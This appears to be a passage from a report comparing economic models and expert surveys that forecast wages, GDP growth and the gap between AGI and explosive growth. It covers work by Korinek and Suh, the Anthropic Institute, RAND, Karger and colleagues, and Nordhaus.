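A worker earns more than a machine above this threshold. Below it, an extra machine and an extra worker are interchangeable, so the wage falls to what a machine earns.

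With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and one unit of labor, output and the wage while labor is scarce are

*Y* = *A* / (*f*²/*K* + (1 − *f*)²)

*w* = (1 − *f*)² × *Y*² / *A*

Here *K* is capital and *A* is the yearly output of one unit of capital once machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh start with *A* = 0.5, *K* = 4.6 and *f* = 0.608, which gives output of 2.14 and a wage of 1.40, or 66 percent of income. The next table shows how the wage changes with automation and the amount of capital, with the starting wage set to 100.

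| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital unchanged | Capital doubled | Capital quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (start) | 100 | 146 | 181 |
| 70% | 83 | 156 | 236 |
| 80% | 44 | 119 | 255 |
| 90% | 36 | 37 | 122 |
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |

If nobody builds more machines, further automation lowers wages from the start. If capital quadruples, wages rise until machines can do almost 80 percent of tasks. When machines can do everything, the wage is 36 percent of its starting level, regardless of how much capital there is. In the basic model, wages therefore always collapse with AGI, and they collapse earlier if automation outpaces the building of machines.

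Without AGI, wages may never fall. Suppose people's share of tasks shrinks by a constant *x* percent a year and never reaches zero. With Korinek and Suh's values, capital can grow by at most 18 percent a year in the long run, and there are three cases:

- If *x* is at most 9, wages grow by 2*x* percent a year.
- If *x* is between 9 and 18, wages grow by 2 × (18 − *x*) percent a year.
- If *x* is above 18, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

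In the business-as-usual scenario, *x* is 1 and wages grow by 2 percent a year. Wages grow fastest when *x* is 9. When *x* is 15, they grow by only 6 percent a year, because automation has nearly caught up with the building of machines.

### Where the 18 percent comes from

Automation by itself adds surprisingly little output. With capital fixed at its starting level, output rises by only 31 percent before further automation stops helping. The rest of the growth comes from building machines, at a long-run rate of

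(0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18 percent a year

This is *GATE*'s formula for consumption growth with different values: 0.5 for the yearly output of a unit of capital, 0.04 for the discount rate, 0.10 for depreciation, and a divisor of 2 instead of 1.45.

To grow this fast, people have to save 56 percent of output. If they saved 30 percent, growth after AGI would be 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 5 percent.

In the five-year scenario, growth passes 10 percent by about year three, when labor stops being scarce, so the gap is about minus two years or less. A 30 percent threshold gives no growth date, because growth settles at 18 percent.

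If the five-year scenario is counted from Hinton's remark in 2023, its third year was 2026, when US growth was still about 2 percent. That is evidence against the scenario as Korinek and Suh simulated it, but AGI could still arrive by 2028 if the model leaves out important delays. Korinek listed organizational frictions, regulation and chip shortages as reasons AGI might spread more slowly than the simulations imply.

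One extension of the model includes part of this delay. In the basic version, existing capital can switch to any newly automated task. In the extension, each machine can do only the task it was built for, so a sudden advance in AI has no immediate effect because the necessary computers do not exist yet. As the number of computers grows, wages fall and the computers' owners earn unusually high returns. Once there are enough computers to replace everyone on the newly automated tasks, wages rise again, provided some tasks still need people.

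### What could keep wages up

In a fourth scenario, AI automates many tasks quickly, but legal or cultural barriers reserve a long tail of other tasks for people. Wages collapse as in the five-year scenario, then start growing again around year nine, when there are enough machines to make labor scarce by comparison. Falling wages therefore don't prove that AGI is close.

Korinek and Suh also consider a government that keeps some work for humans by slowing automation, with the aim of raising wages as much as possible. In the 20-year scenario, the government does not restrict automation until year 14 and then slows it, so wages keep rising instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but the loss eventually approaches everything the economy could have produced. Such a policy would delay the growth date without changing the AGI date.

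Automated research would make both people and machines more productive, so wages could recover even after AGI. Scarce natural resources would hurt workers by slowing the building of machines. If resources such as minerals earn a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor stops being scarce after about 25 years.

These results treat all workers as interchangeable. When Korinek and Suh let skills differ, the labor of the least skilled stops being scarce first, while a shrinking group at the top can earn ever more. The average wage could therefore still be rising after most workers' wages have collapsed.

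### Five inputs for the years to 2030

The Anthropic Institute's model from Korinek and colleagues covers a much shorter period, from 2026 to 2030, and never reaches AGI. It has five inputs for AI: the share of tasks it affects, how often firms use it for those tasks, the gain from each use, the share of uses in which it replaces the worker, and the number of new human tasks for each automated one. In the model, AI can be used only in cognitive jobs, which employ 62 percent of US workers.

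| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of uses that replace the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

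All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI affecting 14 percent of tasks and firms using it on 10 percent of those, so AI is involved in 1.4 percent of work. Under the adoption curves, use rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 19 years in the modest scenario, 9 in the substantial one and 6 in the extreme one. The modest pace is close to the 17 years implied by recent US data on hours worked with AI. The extreme pace is nearer to that of hybrid corn in Iowa, which took about four years.

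| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
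| Unemployment, all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI can help with or do 80 percent of cognitive work by 2030. Extending the scenario's capability curve, which the paper does not do, would bring that share to 95 percent about two years later. Growth would then pass 10 percent at least two years before AI could do nearly all cognitive work, and even longer before AGI in the stricter sense that includes physical work. That order depends on firms adopting AI almost as fast as farmers adopted hybrid corn.

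### How the gains divide between workers and owners

In the substantial scenario, the multiplication introduced at the start gives TFP about 3.2 percent higher, or 2.9 percent in the exact solution. That gain has to go to workers or to the owners of capital. In logarithms,

TFP gain = 0.6 × rise in the wage + 0.4 × rise in the rental price of capital

AI needs machines, so it raises demand for capital, and the rental price of capital rises by 4.6 percent. This increase absorbs 0.018 of the 0.029 gain. Dividing the remaining 0.011 by 0.6 gives a wage increase of 1.9 percent, or 2.1 percent in the full simulation, which includes unemployment. If people could add capital without raising its price, workers would get the whole gain, and wages would be more than 5 percent higher.

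Korinek and colleagues assume that the supply of capital rises 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price. This is half the response found in the long-run study they draw on, but a larger response than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify the high value by arguing that investors worldwide finance computing hardware and can build it within a year or two. In the extreme scenario, whether the average worker gains or loses depends on this assumption.

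| Extra capital for each 1% rise in its rental price | GDP compared with no AI | Average wage compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% (used in the scenarios) | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited, at an unchanged price | +43.3% | +30.1% |

This is the same race between automation and capital as in Korinek and Suh's model. With the same AI capabilities and use, GDP in 2030 could be 21 or 43 percent higher, so a forecast of both still leaves wide uncertainty about output.

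With the baseline capital supply, total labor income in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because workers get 45 percent of an economy that is 32 percent larger. Income from capital is 81 percent higher. Cognitive workers as a group earn 31 percent less, and other workers together gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the cognitive workers' income.

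Whether cognitive workers lose mainly through lower pay or through unemployment depends on how fast their wages adjust. If wages fell immediately to the level at which firms would employ everyone, pay in cognitive jobs would be 42 percent below its path without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, pay would be 2.8 percent above that path and 24 percent would be unemployed. GDP would be 37 percent higher in the first case and 29 percent higher in the second, so slow wage adjustment also reduces growth.

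### What the Anthropic model leaves out

In this model, AI adds little to growth through research. It increases research only by making the economy larger, because research gets a fixed share of GDP. If GDP is 5 percent higher, TFP growth from new ideas rises from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario, the extra research would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only about 10 percent, mostly after 2030. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's web page where readers can enter their own assumptions, describes the extreme scenario as likely to require AI that improves itself. The model includes that self-improvement only as a higher assumed gain from each use.

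The scenario ends in 2030 largely because it leaves out robotics. Over a longer period, robots could start doing the construction and care work that displaced office workers move into, and the 34 percent wage gain in those jobs might disappear.

Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) also objects that the model calculates GDP from supply alone. If many people lost their income, they would spend less, and firms would sell less than they could produce. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge the omission. Weaker demand would hardly affect the modest scenario, but with almost 12 percent unemployment it could lower growth considerably unless the government supported spending.

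The model also comes from a company that sells AI. Anthropic describes it as the work of its economics team. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) identifies Korinek as head of transformative AI economic studies at Anthropic, and Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, also lists the University of Virginia as an affiliation. The model's measure of how many tasks AI affected in mid-2026 is based on use of Anthropic's Claude. Outside economists commented on a draft, including Daron Acemoglu, whose own forecast is among the lowest, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

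The economists say almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains were rising. Those inputs are better early evidence than GDP, because other economic shocks could easily move GDP by more than AI does in 2027.

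### Converting the public's expectations

Korinek and colleagues also used the model to convert ordinary people's expectations of AI into growth forecasts. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs.

Fifty-eight percent of respondents expected AI to be able to build a working software product by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, while 40 percent said it would never make one. The median respondent expected AI to master six of the eight listed tasks, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

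The researchers ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question. The median result was annual growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, and the middle half ranged from 3 to 10 percent. Respondents did not have to consider whether 5 percent growth was plausible, so these results are not the public's own growth forecasts. The conversion also used the substantial scenario's values for capital supply and new tasks, which makes results close to that scenario more likely.

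### RAND's Agent World and Tool World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, compares two economies that are identical in 2025. In Tool World, AI only makes human researchers more productive. In Agent World, AI agents can also fully replace workers and researchers, and eventually help create more agents.

Effective labor in Agent World is the number of people plus the number of agents, with each agent counting as 1 to 10 people. The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware, on which society spends 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year. The price of hardware falls by 15 percent a year until it has dropped by 99 percent. After a "takeoff" year, drawn at random from 2026 to 2030, each unit of computing also supports more agents as hardware gets cheaper.

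Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Growth averages 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, a mean difference of 3.8 percentage points and a median difference of 2.6. In about 2 percent of the simulations, Agent World grows slightly more slowly than Tool World because its agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

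By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme simulations account for much of that gap. If each economy grew at its median rate, 4.6 percent in Agent World and 2.0 percent in Tool World, Agent World's would be only about 1.65 times as large.

Agents are at least as productive as an average worker from the start, yet in most simulations Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull well ahead. Even where agents end up as more than 90 percent of researchers, growth accelerates dramatically only after about 2040, because agents are few at first and new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. A forecaster using these simulations would often get a gap of more than ten years between AGI and 10 percent growth.

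The growth difference depends most on the number of agents that a unit of computing can support, which Sytsma varies a thousandfold. Spending on computing and the agents' research ability also matter a good deal, but the takeoff year matters much less, at least within its four-year range. Better estimates of how much computing an agent needs would therefore improve the growth forecast more than a more precise takeoff date would.

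Sytsma also estimates that bringing takeoff forward by a year would be worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP. Part of this value comes from growth that would have happened anyway, because the calculation moves all growth after takeoff forward by a year. The same formula would give about 20 percent for an economy growing at an ordinary 2 percent.

The spread of the simulations reflects the ranges that Sytsma chose, so it is not a probability distribution for the future. The report calls the takeoff year "pure speculation". It also assumes that the agents are safe, that displaced workers find other roles without disruption, and that electricity shortages are not a constraint.

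### Gaps without dates

The three models differ in what they hold fixed, and this explains much of the difference in their results.

| | Korinek and Suh | Korinek and colleagues | Sytsma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed path of AI | Can do every task after 5 or 20 years | Affects 20 to 50% of tasks by 2030 | Human-level agents from the start |
| Limit on use | Total capital | Assumed adoption curve | Computing hardware |
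| Investment | Households choose, eventually 56% of output | Responds to the rental price of capital | 20 to 30% of output, plus 0.3 to 10% for computing |
| Technology apart from AI | Constant | Improves slightly faster with AI | Agents do research |
| When growth passes 10% | Before AGI | By 2030, in the extreme scenario only | Often not until the 2040s, sometimes never |

Korinek and Suh get fast growth before AGI, while Sytsma often gets it more than a decade after human-level agents appear. The difference is mainly due to how many machine workers are available at the start. Korinek and Suh's basic model lets the whole existing capital stock move to newly automated tasks. Sytsma's agents need computing hardware, which is a small part of that stock and takes years to build up. Sytsma's assumption is more realistic here because factories and buildings cannot turn into AI workers, but investment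 could respond to AGI much more strongly than his fixed shares allow.

Such models can show which combinations of beliefs are consistent. For example, someone who expects AGI in 2030 and 18 percent growth soon afterwards also has to expect people to save and invest far more than they do now, or machines to be much more productive than Korinek and Suh assume. But the models provide no evidence that AGI will arrive in 2030 rather than 2045, because the modeler chooses the date. If that date is wrong by 15 years, the predicted date of faster growth will be wrong by a similar amount.

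The gap may also change with the AGI date. Chips and robots would probably be cheaper and more plentiful in 2045 than in 2030, so AGI that arrived in 2045 could take less time to start doing a large share of the economy's work. A forecaster who moves the AGI date should therefore rerun the model with the capital and prices expected in the new year, instead of adding the old gap to the new date.

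## What experts expect growth to be if advanced AI arrives

A conditional forecast uses expert judgment instead of equations to convert an assumed path of AI progress into a growth rate. A researcher describes what AI will be able to do and asks an expert how fast the economy would grow if that happened. The expert has to allow for adoption, bottlenecks and investment, usually without putting a number on each, so it is hard to tell which assumption produced the answer. But the expert can also consider things that growth models usually leave out, such as trade wars or political unrest.

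The main survey of these expectations is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and colleagues published in March 2026. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the US public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in the AI industry and 25 in policy research. The survey took eight hours to complete on average.

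### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The descriptions differ most clearly in research, software and robotics, but they also cover creative work and running a business.

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software jobs | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems | About half of the jobs that take a person 8 hours | Load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help |
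| Moderate | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid improvements, for example to solar cells | Almost all jobs that take a person up to 5 days | Load dishwashers in any US home as fast as most people |
| Rapid | Years of research take days, weeks or months | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Do housework and plumbing repairs in any home in the world, better than most people |

The rapid scenario is close to AGI at a competitive price, because a capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a suitable professional. However, people still set the overall direction of the work in this scenario.

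Respondents estimated the probability that, at the end of 2030, a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent, for a combined 61.4 percent on moderate or rapid progress. AI experts gave the rapid scenario 16.1 percent, superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent.

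### The growth forecasts

The table shows each group's median forecast of average annual US GDP growth over two five-year periods.

| Group | Period | No scenario assumed | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Economists | 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| AI experts | 2045–2049 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
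| Superforecasters | 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

The forecasts that assume no scenario are roughly the probability-weighted averages of the forecasts for each scenario. For 2025–2029, the economists' medians give 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or about 2.5 percent.

No group's median growth forecast comes close to 10 percent. If the rapid scenario counts as AGI and growth changes steadily between the two periods, these forecasts imply a gap of at least 19 years between AGI and 10 percent growth. Under the same assumptions, the AI experts' median reaches 5 percent around 2043, about 12 years after AGI. The other two groups' medians do not reach 5 percent by 2050.

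These results also suggest that uncertainty about AI's capabilities does not fully explain the flat economic forecasts on Metaculus. The rapid scenario removes much of that uncertainty, but the median growth forecasts are still low.

Individual forecasts vary much more than the medians. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10 percent chance of growth below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. Karger and colleagues also pooled the economists' forecasts into one distribution, which includes both their disagreements and each economist's own uncertainty. Its 90th percentile is 8.4 percent growth. AI experts were more open to very fast growth, and a quarter of them gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more for the same period and scenario.

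### Why the economists expect so little

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes the economists' main reasons. They expected adoption to take decades, as it did for electricity and computers. They also expected energy and chip shortages, an aging population, lower immigration and international conflict to slow growth. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some thought rapid AI progress could lead to war or social collapse. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles.

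Shortages of power plants and chips are a good reason to expect little extra growth before 2030, but a weaker reason to expect little in 2045–2049, because the economy would have had at least 14 years to build more of both. An aging workforce should also matter less if machines can do most jobs cheaply.

In the survey's rapid scenario, the economists expected labor productivity to grow 4.0 percent a year by 2050, about twice its recent rate. But they also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall to 55 percent, from about 62 percent now, so GDP would grow more slowly than productivity.

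In the rapid scenario, the economists expected workers to use generative AI in 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent by 2050. The 2030 figure is not far below the 30 percent of work done with AI in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15 percent. The two measures differ, since a worker may use AI for only a small part of an hour's work. Still, the comparison suggests that slow adoption only partly explains the economists' lower growth forecasts. They probably also expected each use of AI to raise output by less than the extreme scenario assumes.

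### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham has argued that forecasts of AI's economic effects differ mainly because forecasters disagree about progress in AI rather than about economics. Karger and colleagues, who quote him, tested this claim by splitting up the variance of the survey's forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the mean.

Their paper illustrates the method with two hypothetical forecasters.

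| Forecaster | Probability of rapid AI | Growth with rapid AI | Growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Forecaster A expects average growth of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4 percent, and B expects 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.8 percent. Their forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about how likely rapid AI is. If B adopted A's probability of rapid AI, B's forecast would rise to 3.8 percent, closing most of the gap. If B instead adopted A's growth rates, B's forecast would fall to 2.6 percent.

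The decomposition gives the same answer. To combine the two forecasts for each scenario, it gives more weight to the forecaster who considers that scenario more likely. A considers rapid AI four times as likely as B does, so combined growth with rapid AI is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6 percent. Without it, combined growth is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24 percent. The difference is 5.36 points. The forecasters' probabilities are each 0.15 away from their average of 0.25, so disagreement about AI contributes

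0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65

to the variance. Disagreement about growth has a variance of 0.64 with rapid AI and 0.038 without it. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 = 0.19

The total variance is about 6.0, and the rest of it comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

The economists in the survey showed the opposite pattern. For growth in 2025–2029, disagreement about AI progress accounted for 0.3 percent of the variance, while disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1 percent. The economists' own uncertainty made up the remaining 84 percent. For 2045–2049, the two kinds of disagreement accounted for 0.3 and 19.4 percent. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly AI will improve.

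The economists' disagreement about how likely each AI scenario was produced a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points in their 2025–2029 growth forecasts, while their disagreement about AI's effects produced one of about 0.6 points. Disagreement about the scenarios mattered little partly because most economists expected rapid AI to make little difference to growth. Doubling the probability of the rapid scenario to 28 percent, and lowering that of the slow scenario by the same amount, would raise their average forecast by less than 0.2 points. If they had all expected rapid AI to add 16 points to growth, their disagreement about the scenarios would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.3 points.

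### What Cunningham's evidence supports

Cunningham's conclusion fits the published forecasts better than it fits the survey. Several of the low estimates in Cunningham's collection draw on Acemoglu's work. The IMF and European Central Bank estimates use his framework, and the IMF and the Penn Wharton Budget Model both use his figure that firms can profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks exposed to AI. Korinek and Suh get 18 percent growth largely because they assume AI can do everything.

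Forecasts that assume the same AI can still differ because of their economic assumptions. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different values into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times his estimate. Cunningham notes that both forecasts effectively assume AI will not improve. They differ by only 0.6 percentage points, far less than the difference between forecasts for existing AI and forecasts for full automation.

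Unlike the published forecasts, the survey shows how economists' growth expectations change when they assume strong AI. Their median forecast for 2045–2049 rose from 2.5 to 3.5 percent. If they had forecast low growth only because they expected weak AI, it should have risen sharply. This is good evidence that they also disagree with AI modelers about economics, provided that they accepted the scenario.

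### Whether respondents accepted the scenario

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could read the same scenario differently, and the method might then count their disagreement about AI as one about economics. They say respondents' written explanations were fairly consistent. Respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

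That reply supports the decomposition but weakens the growth forecasts. The rapid scenario includes robots that do housework and factory work better than most people. Anyone who assumed slower robotics was forecasting growth under something closer to remote-work-only AI, which could leave physical work as a bottleneck. The growth figures for full AGI might have been higher if everyone had assumed the robots that the scenario describes.

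The decomposition also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. Disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate therefore counts as disagreement about economics. This probably matters little, because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points in 2025–2029. By a rough calculation, this disagreement accounts for 1 or 2 percent of the total variance.

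A more serious problem for the 2045–2049 results is that the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not how it improves afterwards. Two economists could agree that 2030 will match the slow scenario, but one might expect AGI in 2040 and the other in 2080. Their growth forecasts for the late 2040s would then differ because they disagree about AI, but the decomposition would count this as economic disagreement. Its conclusion is therefore more reliable for 2025–2029.

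### Five-year averages

The first forecast period ends a year before the date of the scenarios, so AI would reach its full capabilities only after the period was over. Average growth over the period can also be well below growth in its last year if growth accelerates late. In the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, AI makes GDP 8.3 percent larger by the start of 2030. If growth without AI is 2 percent a year, growth averages 3.6 percent over 2025–2029 but is 5.4 percent in the last year. In the extreme scenario, growth averages about 8 percent and reaches 15 percent in the last year.

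The economists' median forecast of 3.3 percent in the rapid scenario is therefore only slightly below the substantial scenario's average, and could be consistent with growth of around 5 percent in 2029. The extreme scenario's average is above 6.4 percent, the 90th percentile of the economists' pooled forecasts, so most of them would consider that scenario very unlikely even with rapid AI.

The later period avoids this problem but leaves a 15-year gap. If growth reached 20 percent in the 2030s and then slowed because of limits on land, energy or people's wish to consume, a forecast for 2045–2049 would miss the acceleration. It is unclear how many respondents had such a path in mind, but the survey does not rule out an earlier growth date.

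### Who answered, and how past growth affected them

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. They dropped 26 who did not meet the entry criteria. Only two of the remaining economists came from the group of especially well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The economists who answered were also younger and more often European than those invited.

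The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American economists, which lowered the median forecast in the rapid scenario from 3.5 to 3.3 percent for 2025–2029, and from 4.0 to 3.5 percent for 2045–2049. This suggests that a fuller sample of senior economists would have lowered the forecasts. But people interested in AI may have been more willing to spend eight hours on the survey, and weighting by age or region can't correct for that.

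Respondents also saw a chart of past growth while entering their forecasts, which Karger and colleagues say may have kept their answers too close to past rates. That would matter most in the rapid scenario, because no earlier period included machines that could do most human work. When the Anthropic Institute used a model to convert US adults' expectations of AI into growth forecasts, the median was 5.3 percent in 2030. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public's own median forecast was 2.4 percent for 2025–2029, or 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario. Anchoring on the chart could explain some of the difference, but the surveys also asked different people different questions, and the model could be too optimistic.

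### Later surveys and progress since then

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers questions about AI every month. The panel included 54 economists, 126 AI experts, 51 computer scientists and 55 superforecasters. The table compares the panel's medians with those of the main survey, as Karger and colleagues report them.

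| Group | Probability of rapid AI, main survey | Probability of rapid AI, LEAP | Growth in 2050 with rapid AI, main survey | Growth in 2050 with rapid AI, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 23% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | 15% | Not surveyed | 5.5% |

LEAP's members thought rapid AI was more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but their growth forecasts were similar. The higher probabilities may reflect several months of AI progress or a different sample. The growth forecasts may not be fully comparable. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who took part in LEAP, says the panel's question covered average growth over 2030–2050, while the main survey's covered only the last five years of that period.

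Bayesian Investor's own forecast for those 20 years was 32 percent a year, with a 10 percent chance of less than 11 percent. The US economy would become about 260 times as large at 32 percent a year, compared with 1.6 times as large at 2.5 percent. The medians in the table don't show disagreements of this size.

AI has since advanced quickly in some of the areas the scenarios describe. In August 2025, according to METR figures that Karger and colleagues cite, GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about 2.3 hours, with a 50 percent success rate. If that length doubled every 131 days, in line with the trend described earlier, it would have passed eight hours around April 2026, roughly matching the slow scenario's standard for software more than four years early. It would pass five working days in early 2027, although the moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all jobs of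 that length, not half. In 2026, AI also generated a batch of hundreds of mathematical papers, many with proofs that a computer can check, which makes the slow scenario's description of research look out of date. Robots, which the scenarios also cover, could still lag behind.

This progress is a reason to raise the 14 percent probability of rapid AI. It is a much weaker reason to change the 3.5 percent growth forecast, which is already conditional on rapid AI. US growth has also stayed near its usual rate while AI improved, as most respondents expected.

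A later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. If the experts in the growth survey had similar dates in mind, their growth forecasts of 2.5 to 3 percent for 2045–2049 mostly describe an economy before AGI and imply little about growth after it. In that case, only the rapid-scenario forecasts can help to estimate the gap.

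## Inferring AI dates from growth forecasts and market prices

Forecasters can also use economic models in reverse, to infer when AGI will arrive from expectations about growth. Economists forecast growth regularly, and bond prices reflect what investors expect of the economy decades ahead. Forecasters could compare the AGI dates inferred from these expectations with the dates that AI researchers give. But expected growth alone doesn't determine a date, because a growth model can produce the same path of growth from many different paths of AI progress.

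Suppose AI can do 30 percent of tasks and firms use it on 40 percent of those. AI then does 12 percent of all work. It also does 12 percent if it can do 60 percent of tasks and firms use it on 20 percent of those. In the formula behind the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, both economies get the same productivity gain, but the second is closer to AGI. Under the illustrative automation function used earlier, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, AI would be able to do every task after 4.7 years in the first economy and 2.7 years in the second.

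A probability of explosive growth also doesn't determine the probability of AGI. If only AGI can cause explosive growth, a 12 percent chance of explosive growth by some year could reflect a 60 percent chance of AGI by then and a 20 percent chance that AGI, if it arrives, causes explosive growth in time, or a 20 percent chance of AGI and a 60 percent chance that it does.

High growth narrows the possible states of AI more than low growth does. Under the ceiling formula with an elasticity of 0.7 or less, a decade of 30 percent growth would require machines to take over at least half of the tasks humans do today. Growth of 2 percent is compatible with weak AI, with strong AI that few firms use, and with AGI that arrived very recently.

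### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in US data. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, people and "information capital" produce output together, and the information capital improves quickly. If capital's share of income is *α*, output grows at

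*α* × growth of effective capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labor

If effective capital grows by 20 percent a year and labor does not grow, output grows by 8 percent a year when capital's share, *α*, is 40 percent and by 16 percent when it is 80 percent. Capital's share keeps rising only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above one. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Growth passes 20 percent when capital's share reaches about 80 percent.

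Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to US data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above one | Close to one, and impossible to tell from one | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising capital share of income | Up by almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% only around 2100 |
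| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Faster productivity growth outside information technology, which would reveal unmeasured progress in computing | No broad acceleration | Negative |

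He also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would raise average growth. In data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, consumers had shifted slightly the other way, lowering growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Another decade of data barely changes the result of the one test that gives a date. The US labor share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47.3 percent for capital. If capital's share rises at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent in the mid-2090s.

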